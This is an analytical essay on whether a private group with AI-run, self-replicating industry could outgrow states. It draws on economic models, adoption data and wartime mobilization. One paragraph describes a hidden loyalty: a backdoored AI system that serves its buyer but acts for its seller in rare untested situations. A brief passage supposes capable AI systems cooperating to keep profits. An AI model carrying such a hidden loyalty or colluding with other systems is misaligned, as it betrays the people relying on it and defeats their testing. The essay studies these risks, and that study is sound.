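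Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published around the start of 2021, he wrote that his original argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals find 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rivals find those 300 ideas in less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

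The hoard grows that fast only if the leader makes most of its progress itself. The lead in time would stay constant if every project relied entirely on its own discoveries, but it shrinks sharply if the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources that its rivals can also read.

This correction weakens the case for a lead decisive enough to conquer the world, but it changes less for relative share, which depends on how many doublings fit into the lead, as the head-start formula shows. A three-year lead with yearly doubling contains three doublings. If everything speeds up tenfold, the lead shrinks to about four months and the doubling time to about five weeks, so the lead still contains three doublings. Faster progress therefore helps the leading group only if its lead shrinks more slowly than its doubling time. Kokotajlo thinks that is possible because people will not get ten times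 better at spying, but he remained unsure whether this would be enough to offset the shrinking of the lead.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied in his review that a company need not fight its government if it can win control through lobbying and political campaigning. He added that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

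Kokotajlo raised the subject again in a public question session, *AMA*, where Christiano put the chance at perhaps 5% that a leader would use powerful AI so narrowly that the world economy did not noticeably speed up. He reasoned that a country that did this would need a very large lead, because it would be competing with others that used AI across their whole economies. Donald Hobson, another participant, replied that a small lead could be enough if a company can't capture much of the money its technology makes, or if money buys little extra progress, perhaps because the best researchers are too committed to change sides or nobody will sell chips. He added that using a technology in public may teach competitors how it works, so a company should ask whether releasing one unit of research pays for more than one new unit.

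A self-replicating industry can do better than most inventions on Hobson's test. Its owners can use their robots in their own mines and factories, which adds capacity and reveals little to outsiders. Christiano's objection is also somewhat weaker here, because the owners would be using their technology heavily without selling it. His point about trade still applies as long as they have to buy inputs from others.

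### The gap in 2026

None of these arguments shows how long a lead would be. The best measurements are for AI models. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Developers publish the trained parameters of open-weight models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also close together at the frontier.

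A four-month lead would give little advantage at today's estimated growth rates. An industry that doubles yearly grows by 26% in four months. Even if it doubled monthly, and so grew sixteenfold, a group that started with $1 trillion would still be far behind the rest of the world.

The four months may understate the gap, because it compares models that companies have released. Companies increasingly give their strongest systems to selected customers first:

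- **Claude Mythos.** In spring 2026 Anthropic limited this model, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, to its staff and a few customers. It then added partners such as Apple, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their defences.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI began its release in September 2026 with a limited set of organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days, but without the most advanced hacking abilities.
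- **Gemini 4 Argon.** Google announced it at the end of September with restricted access.

The companies' stated concern with Mythos and Astra was hacking, and most of Astra's abilities were due to reach ordinary customers quickly. These releases are therefore weak evidence that companies will hoard technology for commercial advantage, but they do show that a developer can withhold its strongest system and decide who gets it. A group that released nothing would also stop rivals from training on its models' output, which is one way followers keep up today.

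None of these figures measures robotics. A government with an excellent AI model still needs robots with good hands and motors, plants to build them, and data from robots doing real work. A four-month gap in language models could accompany a gap of years in robot factories, or no gap if several firms sell good robots.

On the other hand, incumbents would only need to copy the robots and the AI that runs them. In Binder's calculation, most of the cost lies in power stations, buildings and heavy machinery, which incumbents already know how to build. Engineers can learn a great deal about a robot's body by taking it apart, but they probably can't recover its training that way, so the AI is likely to be harder to copy.

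### Buying from the group

Incumbents might buy the technology from the private group. Their factories would then grow as fast as the group's, but the incumbents would depend on the group they were trying to counterbalance.

Suppose the world's industry doubles every year, and the group charges incumbents a fixed fraction f of all the new capacity they build in return for access to its AI and robots. If the group reinvests everything it receives, then after t doublings the incumbents' share of world capacity falls to 2^(−f × t) times its starting value. The group's starting size hardly affects this result.

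| Fraction of new capacity paid to the group | Group owns half, if industry doubles yearly | Group owns half, if industry doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 20 months |
| 10% | 10 years | 10 months |
| 25% | 4 years | 4 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 2 months |

With a 10% fee, incumbents would still be growing at nine-tenths of full speed when their contracts had given the group half the world's industry. If growth stops after about 13 doublings, roughly when industry would be using as much energy as the Earth gets in sunlight, a fee below 8% would not get the group to half. Governments can also tax the group's income from these sales, so the group's share depends on the fee after tax. Kokotajlo accepts that other governments would collect a substantial part of the profits if the leading country allows them to tax production on their soil.

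The terms of access could hurt incumbents as much as the price. The group might sell only last year's robots, forbid customers to use its AI to design competing machines, or refuse to equip arms factories. Mythos is a small example of this problem, because a government that needed the model to protect its own networks would depend on a private company to decide who may use it.

Purchased machines also need software updates, spare parts and replacement chips. A state that has bought a million robots can use them until they wear out, but if it can't make their control chips, its industry stops growing when the private group stops supplying the chips. This is the ASML problem in reverse, because the private group now controls the part that everyone else needs.

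The hardest risk to detect is a hidden loyalty, where the seller trains an AI system to work well for the buyer but to act for the seller in some rare situation. Ordinary testing might never produce that situation. A government could believe it had matched the group's industry, then find in a confrontation that part of its own capacity worked for the other side. Nobody has shown that a seller could plant such a loyalty in an industrial system and keep it hidden, but a government couldn't safely assume it was impossible.

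Buying from several suppliers removes much of this dependence. Competing sellers would push the price down, and Davidson thinks German manufacturers might then keep most of the gains. A government could replace a supplier that cut it off, and use one company's AI to inspect another's. Kokotajlo doubts that competition would be strong enough. He expects there to be only a few AI companies, and thinks their very capable systems would find ways to cooperate and keep most of the profit. He compares them to the European powers after 1500, which competed fiercely while the peoples of the Americas, Africa and Asia who supplied land and labour got little of the gain.

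The suppliers also have to be independent of each other. Three robot makers that run the same company's AI or buy the same company's chips are effectively a single supplier, because they all depend on that company. A national project like the one Kokotajlo imagined, which pooled every American developer's computing power, would remove the alternatives at once.

Open-weight models give a government a fallback that no seller can withdraw, because it can keep a copy on its own computers. They also limit what a seller can charge, since a buyer would pay only for the few months' improvement that the seller's model has over them. If that lead is four months, it is worth about a quarter more capacity when capacity doubles yearly and sixteen times as much when it doubles monthly, so the fallback protects buyers least when growth is fastest. For robots, the equivalent would be a set of plants on the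 state's own territory that could make every part of the next set. No such plants exist yet, so a government would have to ask for them in its first contracts, before it depended on the seller.

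## How quickly do states and large firms put such technology to use?

An incumbent that can buy the group's robots still has to install them, power them and reorganise its factories around them. American factories took decades to do this with electric motors. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in those factories in 1899, and they took about another twenty years to pass half. Any factory owner could buy a motor, but most of the benefit came with a new kind of building, because the old ones packed their machines around the shafts and belts of a single steam engine. Owners were slow to scrap a plant that still worked.

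This delay is the adoption lag, and it comes on top of any delay in getting access.

### Who has robots now

Industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld car bodies and handle parts, show how fast factories take up a machine that anyone can buy. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body for robot makers, publishes the standard count. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reported that the number at work had risen 9% in a year. The table combines the federation's installation figures with the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers from its *Roboterdichte* ("robot density", 2026).

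| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

China installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, but it has so many factory workers that it ranks only 19th in robots per worker. South Korea has about one robot for every nine manufacturing workers. The world average is one for every 66, more than sixty years after the first robot went on sale. Firms own nearly all of these robots, so a country's total consists mainly of machines its government doesn't own.

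Robots have also spread unevenly between industries, even in China, the country that buys the most. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that electronics makers in China installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together 72% of the total. Industries that were new to robots did not take them up steadily. Food and drink makers cut their installations by 37% after an 86% rise the year before, and textile firms cut theirs by 92%.

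Over the five years to 2025, robot density rose 147% in China, 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America. At those rates, it would double in just under four years in China, more than eleven in the European Union and about sixteen in North America. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations worldwide to reach 806,000 in 2029. That implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026, which would double installations in about ten years.

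Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of AGI. Going from 603,000 to 10 million takes four doublings, or about forty years at the federation's forecast pace. The two forecasts are compatible because the federation is projecting demand for machines that engineers must set up for each job, and a robot that could take instructions like a worker would suit far more buyers. Still, the federation's figures show how incumbents adopt a useful machine when nothing forces them to hurry, and no region comes close to doubling every year.

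Humanoid robots are much scarcer than robot arms. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025, most of them by Chinese firms. Agibot shipped about 5,000, Unitree about 4,200 and UBTech about 1,000. The best-known American makers, Tesla and Figure, shipped at most a few hundred each. According to Binder, Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Many of the early buyers were laboratories and universities, so the shipments are better evidence of who can build humanoids than of who can use them.

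### Firms and AI

Even AI software, which needs no factory floor, may take years to spread through firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to answers to the same question in a Census Bureau survey. If adoption follows the usual S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, that pace would take AI to half of firms in a little over three years and to four-fifths in about seven. These figures count a firm as a user even if AI only drafts a few letters there.

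Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and the profit effects may come later. But an incumbent that has bought AI and gained no output from it hasn't improved its share relative to a private group.

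### What two governments got for their money

China has had a national robotics strategy for about ten years. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth. The federation has also reported a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, across high-tech industries, including robotics.

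China has around 2 million industrial robots, roughly two-fifths of the world's. Chinese makers supplied 55% of the robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025, so the country can now meet much of its own demand, though foreign makers' sales grew faster. Jane Heffner, the federation's president, credits the national strategy for China's adoption of robots. But China's car and electronics industries, the largest in the world, would have bought many robots without it, and nobody has measured how many.

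The American military tried to move faster with a much smaller programme. In August 2023 the Defense Department announced Replicator, which was to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, for about $500 million a year. After two years, press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. The department had access to the technology from the start, as well as a deadline and a large domestic industry. But Replicator used less than a thousandth of the defence budget, so the shortfall is better evidence of how the department buys things than of what it could do if the programme were its main purpose.

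The Pentagon's next attempt, the Drone Dominance Program, set aside about $1 billion for several hundred thousand small attack drones over roughly two years, starting with an order for 30,000 at about $5,000 each. Replicator's record is a good reason to doubt that target until the drones arrive.

Neither country was trying to make its robots build more robots. China's programme is the closer comparison because it put machines into thousands of ordinary factories. After ten years, China has one industrial robot for every 52 manufacturing workers.

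### The historical record

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. Few countries have records of when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its later growth in use, which differs between early and late adopters. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

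Comin and Martí Mestieri extended the work in 2018 to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag across all the technologies was 42 years, but it was only 14 for personal computers and mobile phones, and six for the internet. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses their results to estimate how far poor countries might trail in AI.

These lags are measured from invention, which is too early for a comparison with the head start. The gap between fast and slow adopters is a better measure. Latham-Proença ranks countries by adoption speed and compares the one a tenth of the way down with the one nine-tenths of the way down. The gap is six years for both the internet and personal computers, and eight for mobile phones. The United States, China, Japan and the larger European countries would probably be near the front, with gaps of a few years at most.

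Comin and Mestieri also measured how heavily each country used a technology once it had arrived. Non-Western countries used technologies on average 47% as intensively as Western ones. Arrival lags shrank over the two centuries, but the difference in intensity grew. They attribute most of the widening gap in world incomes since the mid-1800s to that growing difference. A state could therefore have the group's robots within a year and still use only a fraction as many as the group ten years later.

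Armies have a strong motive to adopt new technology, because those that fall behind can lose wars. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on money and organisation. The financial factors are the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational factors are how much a force spends on experiments, how old and settled it is, and how narrowly it defines its job.

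Horowitz tested the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, a new style of battleship fleet, and suicide bombing. Carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, and very few navies adopted them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, so money can't explain who took it up. Newer groups adopted it readily, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

By this theory, states should find robots affordable, because each machine is cheap and has civilian uses. The obstacle would be organisational. An army that replaces soldiers with robots has to abolish units, careers and habits of command, and a ministry that runs an automated steelworks has to give up much of its staff's work. Extending the theory to industry is a guess, since Horowitz's cases concern armed forces and militant groups, but incumbents are also large, old organisations.

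*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, compares two cases to explain why rivals find modern weapons so hard to copy. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, within a few years, using its existing shipyards and steelworks. China had far more money and used stolen designs, but still struggled to copy American stealth fighters. The F-22 entered American service in 2005, and its Chinese counterpart, the J-20, entered service in 2017.

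The paper's explanation is that weapons have become so complex that most of the knowledge needed to build them lies in the experience of the teams that do so, which a spy can't copy. A robot industry depends on both kinds of product. Power stations and steelworks resemble the battleship, since many countries already build them, whereas advanced chips and their software resemble the fighter. An incumbent can buy chips and software instead of learning to make them, but only while somebody will sell them.

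### A fixed lag in a fast-growing economy

Latham-Proença's model explains why followers might trail by a fixed number of years. He treats production as a long list of tasks, such as driving a lorry or welding a joint, that a person or a machine can do. A firm automates a task once a machine is cheaper than a person. The cost of using a person is the wage divided by how much work the person gets through. The cost of using a machine is higher for harder tasks and in places with expensive credit, tariffs, unreliable power or too few engineers, and it falls by the same percentage every year.

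Because machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, a country where machines compare less favourably with workers makes each switch later, and always by the same interval:

D = h × log₂(R)

Here D is the lag behind the leading economy, h is the time machine costs take to halve, and R is how many times higher the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is than in the leading economy. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times higher, the lag is about ten years. In this formula, the lag does not depend on how difficult the tasks are.

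His central estimate of the delay for poor countries is also ten years. He starts with the six to eight years by which technologies arrive later there and adds a few more because they are used less, though he gives substantial probability to a delay of 15 or 20 years. He then assumes that automation takes 15 years and raises annual growth from 2% to 18%, the latter figure coming from a published simulation of a fully automated economy. A developing country that starts ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had with no delay. The gap stops widening in year 25, but nothing in the model closes it. If machines take over only half of the tasks people now do, growth reaches 7.7%, and the delayed country still has more than half of the income it would otherwise have had.

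Growth of 18% a year means a doubling about every four years. In an industry that doubles every year, a ten-year lag leaves the latecomer ten doublings behind, a factor of about 1,000. A fixed lag therefore has the same effect as a rival's head start of the same length.

But a ten-year lag and yearly doubling may not go together. Latham-Proença points out that the fall in machine costs that speeds up automation at the frontier also shortens the lag, so a very fast takeoff with a very long lag is hard to get from his model. Combining his formula with the head-start formula gives the group's gain in relative size as R^(h/T), where T is the doubling time. For an industry that doubles yearly:

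| Machine costs halve every | Lag if R = 2 | Group's gain | Lag if R = 10 | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 8 times | 10 years | 1,000 times |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 times | 3.3 years | 10 times |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.4 times | 20 months | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.2 times | 10 months | 1.8 times |

The result depends on how much costs fall each time the industry doubles. Solar panels have become about a fifth cheaper with each doubling of total production. If robots did the same, their cost would halve about every three doublings, however long a doubling took. The gain would then be roughly R cubed, and faster growth would neither help nor hurt the followers.

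For a rich state facing a private group in its own territory, R should be close to 1, because the group and its competitors hire in the same labour market, borrow from similar banks and use the same power grid. But if the group sells its robots at twice their cost, R is about 2, and buyers automate each task one halving time later than the group does. The group's prices can create a lag even if it sells to everyone. Poor countries would face the markup in addition to their existing disadvantages.

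The formula covers only when a machine becomes worth buying. Installing it, training people and reorganizing the firm take longer, so Latham-Proença adds extra years. He also warns that the historical lags come from tractors, telephones and the internet, which brought ordinary rewards. Much larger rewards should speed up adoption if firms' reluctance caused the delays, but they would help less if the obstacles were power, skills or a shortage of machines. In a shortage, sellers would supply high-wage countries first. The model leaves out trade, capital flows and who owns the AI.

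### Workers or machines?

Binder expects AI workers to spread through the economy as newly arrived skilled labourers would, so he thinks the record of past machines such as cars and trains is the wrong guide. Cars were of little use until there were roads and filling stations, but a skilled worker who joins a firm can use its existing tools, learn how it does things, and ask when something is unclear. If AI can do this, the firm doesn't have to reorganise before it benefits, and the AI can do much of the later reorganising itself. Binder adds that firms and individuals took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

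He also argues that regulation would not hold everyone back. If one American state kept the robots out, the factories would go up in a neighbouring state, and if the United States refused the technology, China might not. This supports the sceptic, because governments are unlikely to all lag behind a private group at once. But any government that did refuse would still be exposed, and that might include the one where the group operates.

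The 2026 surveys can't refute Binder's argument, because current AI agents fall well short of the workers he describes. If agents could do what a good employee does, the flat profit figure would be hard to explain. Binder also acknowledges that his argument is stronger for software than for factories. A million new engineers could redesign a country's industry within months, but building it would still take robots, cranes and electricity, and he estimates that electricity generation takes about four years to double. Most of the lag would then come from construction, which a government can speed up by moving materials and labour from other uses.

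A lag of one to five years seems reasonable for a rich state that can buy working robots. The low end depends on Binder being right about AI workers and on the state already having suitable factories. The high end is closer to what the spread of computers and the growth of China's robot stock suggest. If industry doubles yearly, a lag in this range would multiply the group's relative size by two to 32, and a group that began with $1 trillion of capital would still be smaller than the United States. If industry doubles monthly, even a one-year lag would be long enough for that group to pass the rest of the world.

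## How fast could a state redirect its existing industry?

A state that gets hold of the group's robots still has an economy that grew up to make other things. Binder estimates what such an economy is worth with a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his essay. The country starts with no automated industry. Each year, investors or the government spend a fraction s of national output Y on machines, buildings and materials for a new, fully automated sector, which puts everything it makes back into its own growth. If the sector has capital K and grows by itself at rate g, then

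dK/dt = gK + sY

and, starting from nothing,

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

National output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy does. If it takes κ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when K = κY, and solving for the date gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + κg/s)

Halving s delays the doubling of output by at most one doubling time of the automated sector, because s appears only inside the logarithm. Binder takes 13% of GDP as roughly the most the United States could divert, because the country now spends that much on structures, equipment and housing, and most of the rest of the economy makes things an automated factory can't use. At 13%, output doubles in about five years, and at 0.1% in about twelve. These figures are for an automated sector that grows at a rate of about 0.6 a year, doubling every 14 months, and for capital worth about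 three years of output.

### What size is worth

The same formula shows how much a state gains from being large. At any date K is proportional to s, so if the state and the group start together and the state spends 130 times as much, its automated sector is 130 times as large. If the group starts earlier, the state eventually draws level only if the head start is shorter than ln(R)/g, where R is the ratio of the state's yearly spending to the group's. Suppose the United States spends 13% of its output, about $4 trillion a year:

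| Group spends each year | Share of US output | Head start that the state's spending cancels |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.1% | 8 years |
| $300 billion | 1% | 4.3 years |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 2.3 years |

These figures overstate the state's advantage. The $4 trillion is everything Americans build in a year, including houses, and no government controls all of it. If Washington could redirect only a tenth of that, it would cancel just under six months of the head start of a group that spent $300 billion a year. The state's size helps only as far as it can mobilize its industry, and the toy model leaves out how hard that is. It also treats every dollar of output as equally useful, whether it came from a machine-tool plant or a hairdresser.

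### The wrong mix of factories

Binder's second model drops that simplification. It divides the American economy into 71 industries, each limited by its existing plant and by what the other industries need from it. A planner continuously decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new plant. The planner must keep household consumption and net exports at today's levels, and tries to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible.

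A planner's exact goal hardly affects what to build first if the goal is years away. According to the turnpike theorem in growth theory, an economy with a distant target does best by first building up whatever mix of industries grows fastest, then switching to the target at the end. A state that wanted as many weapons as possible in ten years would therefore spend most of the decade building machinery, steelworks and power stations. A state that wanted weapons next year wouldn't have time for this build-up.

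In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months, because America makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires and can move resources into them quickly. Electricity, gas and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to grow. They are already a large part of the economy, so the rest of the economy has fewer resources to divert to them, and each extra unit of energy takes a lot of capital. Since every other industry needs energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

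| Time for energy output to grow | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and chips cost nothing | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and chips at estimated cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Estimated cost, all plant running day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it lacked at the start. After a few doublings it grows at close to its maximum rate.

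We can also use the table to estimate how much the wrong starting mix slows growth. With plant running day and night, an economy that already had the right mix would grow eightfold in 2.9 years, two years sooner than the real one. At ordinary hours, it would take 3.9 years instead of 7.7. A group that began with a small but balanced set of plants would therefore grow four- to sevenfold relative to the state while the state rearranged its economy. This gain would add to any head start the group had in getting the technology. A group that began with $1 trillion of capital would still be much smaller than the United States.

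Construction time adds to the delay. Binder estimates that a large industrial site can now go from breaking ground to operation in about six months at best, though most factories take one to two years. Adding a lag of half a year for buildings and a few weeks for equipment raises the 2.4-year figure to about four years. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he set the lags separately for each industry, and the long-run growth rate hardly changed.

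Binder tested how much time a government could save by converting what it already has, by letting the planner demolish existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. Even when nothing was lost in the conversion, this brought the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most. Most capital is in use making things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which doesn't help build a factory.

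By year four the model economy has about 20 million robots, roughly four times as many as the world's factories use now, and by year eight it has hundreds of millions.

Several of the assumptions help the state. Binder's model starts with full automation, so it leaves out the years a real economy would spend adopting the technology. The planner knows every industry's needs in advance, never makes a mistake and can direct everything. Binder expects delays while investors notice the opportunity and builders learn automated construction. On the other hand, he points out that the economy will probably have moved some way towards automation by the time AGI arrives, and his model leaves out improvements in technology.

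Binder explains the series in the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). The person who reposted the interview on a discussion forum objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That objection is fair, and for this question the weak point in the analyses is the planner. The best test of the planner is what real governments have achieved when they tried to redirect an economy.

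### America from 1940 to 1944

In May 1940, with France collapsing, President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft that year.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Tanks | 300 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 29,500 | 17,600 |
| Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8 | 19 | 16 |
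| Machine tools ($ million) | 440 | 775 | 1,320 | 1,180 | 500 |

US aircraft output doubled four times in four years, with three of those doublings in the first two years. Machine tool output peaked in 1942, before aircraft or ship output, so the country roughly followed the strategy described by the turnpike theorem, building production machinery first and final goods later.

Total industrial production nearly doubled between 1940 and 1943. Most of the much larger growth in arms output came from moving factories, steel and workers out of other uses. A government can do this much faster than it can enlarge an economy, but only once. By 1944 there was little left to move, and output levelled off.

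The time from order to mass production depended on how much had to be built first. Chrysler began building a tank factory near Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first tank the following April, before the building was complete. The government announced an emergency programme of cargo ships, later called Liberty ships, in January 1941. The first entered service that December, and the yards were building them in large numbers by the second half of 1942. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941, completed only a few dozen aircraft by the end of 1942, and reached its peak of more than 400 a month in 1944. Overall, such programmes seem to have taken at least seven months to produce a first unit and one and a half to three years to reach mass production. Earlier British and French orders helped, because they had paid for new aircraft-engine capacity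 before the American orders came.

Private firms were reluctant to pay for plants that might be worthless after the war, so the US government paid. In August 1940 it set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which financed factories, kept ownership of them and leased them to manufacturers, sometimes for a dollar a year. The corporation spent around $7 billion on some 2,300 projects, including Willow Run. By the end of the war it owned roughly a tenth of American industrial capacity, including nearly all the synthetic-rubber plants and most of the aircraft plants. A government that wanted its own self-replicating industry could also finance and own the plants and hire firms to run them.

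Washington also had to decide who got steel, copper, aluminium and machine tools. It began with priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier had to fill first. By 1942 the military had handed out so many top ratings that a contractor with one might still get no steel. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942 to run industry, replaced the ratings for the main metals with the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each claimant a definite tonnage. The plan took full effect only in mid-1943, three years after the rearmament drive began.

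The armed forces also asked for too much. In the autumn of 1942 economists at the board, including Simon Kuznets, showed that the military programme for 1943 called for more than the country could produce, and after a bitter argument the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut it by more than a tenth. Planners made this mistake even with the best economic statisticians of the period on the staff, whereas Binder's planner never orders more than exists.

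Limits on civilian goods freed whole industries for war production. American car makers built almost four million passenger cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943, because the War Production Board stopped civilian car production in February 1942. Their engineers, machine shops and suppliers switched to making tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines.

Electricity behaved as Binder's model would suggest. Generation rose by 55% between 1940 and 1944, but generating capacity rose by only about a fifth, so most of the extra power came from running existing stations harder. The board held up some power projects to save metal for arms. Aluminium output more than quadrupled in three years from a small base, while steel output rose by about a third. A government that wanted growth more than weapons would have built more power stations, but there is nothing close to a doubling of electricity supply in 2.4 years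 in the American record.

### Would it work as well again?

In 1940 the United States had a lot of unused capacity. Almost 15% of the labour force was unemployed by the official count, or nearly 10% if people on government relief projects count as employed. By 1944 unemployment was about 1%. Much of the rise in output came from hiring the unemployed, bringing in women who had not worked for wages, and running plants for longer hours. A country with full employment would have to take workers from other industries, at least until robots could do the work.

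Manufacturing was also a bigger part of the American economy in 1940, when it employed about a third of workers outside farming. It employs about 8% today, so there are fewer tool rooms and production engineers to redirect. China, which produces nearly a third of the world's manufactured goods, is now closer to the position America held then.

The economist Alexander Field argued in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that mobilization damaged productivity. He found that output per unit of labour and capital fell in manufacturing as a whole during the war, although many historians had credited the war with teaching American industry to produce more efficiently. Efficiency did improve for some products, and shipyards roughly halved the hours of labour that went into a Liberty ship. But firms switched suddenly to products they had little experience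 of making, Japan cut off natural rubber, plants stood idle waiting for parts, and managers hoarded scarce materials. Much of what workers learned about making bombers was of no use after 1945.

Field's finding matters here because the state is trying to increase its growth rate, whereas in 1942 the United States was trying to win a war, whatever resources that took. Arms output can rise sixteenfold while industry becomes less efficient. But a self-replicating industry with the same stoppages and hoarding would take longer to double each time.

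AI might remove some of that cost. Forethought expects AI systems to direct human workers through phones and cameras before robots are good enough, and guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate combines three gains: ordinary workers would come close to the best ones (about twofold), badly run firms would catch up with well-run firms (threefold), and office workers would move to manual jobs (twofold). That would be a large advantage for incumbents, which have nearly all the workers and factories. If a private robot industry doubled its output every year, a tenfold rise would make up for more than three years of its head start.

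A tenfold rise seems too high for heavy industry, though. The three factors multiply only if machines, power and materials keep up with the people. A blast furnace already runs day and night, so good advice won't get ten times as much iron from it. In Binder's model, running all existing plant around the clock cuts the first doubling of energy from 4.3 years to 2.4, which is a big gain but far from tenfold growth. A state could still make this gain as soon as it has capable AI, even without robots.

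### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is a recent example of a state rapidly raising output of a new machine under pressure. It had a handful of military drone makers when Russia invaded in February 2022, and several hundred by 2025. Ukrainian officials say the country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024. They also say that capacity for first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video and crashes into a target, rose from about 20,000 a month at the start of 2024 to about 200,000 a month a year later, doubling every three to four months. Ukraine's economy is less than a hundredth the size of the American one.

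The government did this mostly through incentives and looser rules rather than commands. It cut import duties and licensing requirements, let manufacturers earn a higher profit on military orders, and bought from almost anyone whose drones worked at the front. Soldiers reported faults directly to workshops, which could change a design within weeks. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, by contrast, fell far short of its target.

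Ukrainian workshops assembled drones costing a few hundred dollars each, which did not require heavy industry such as steelworks. Most of the motors, batteries, magnets and camera chips came from China, where the consumer-electronics industry already produced them by the million. When China tightened controls on drone-part exports in 2023 and 2024, Ukrainian makers had to look for other suppliers and make more parts at home.

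Artillery shells are a useful comparison because they need forges, machining lines and explosives plants. The United States made about 14,000 155-millimetre shells a month before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and about 40,000 by early 2025, less than half of the 100,000 it was aiming for by that October. Ukraine could increase drone production faster because the supply chain for parts already existed. Robots could have one too, since their motors, batteries and sensors resemble those of cars. An incumbent state with good AI and open access to parts might multiply its robot output very quickly, perhaps as quickly as Ukraine multiplied drones, until the slower growth of metal and electricity supplies limited it. If the private group or a hostile country controlled a crucial part, the state couldn't achieve even that initial increase.

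### Claiming the machinery first

The state and the group would want the same things at the same time. In Binder's account of the first years after AGI, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods rise instead of falling, and idle factories come back into use. A government that only bought on the open market would pay those prices and wait in the same queues as other buyers. The wait for some equipment is already long. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer in the United States at about two and a half years.

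A rich group could afford to compete with a state for machine tools. World production of machine tools is worth roughly $90 billion a year, so a group with $1 trillion could in principle buy a full year's output and still have most of its money, although prices would soar long before it finished. The inputs that determine how fast industry grows are a small part of the economy, so a GDP a hundred times larger gives a state much less protection than it seems to.

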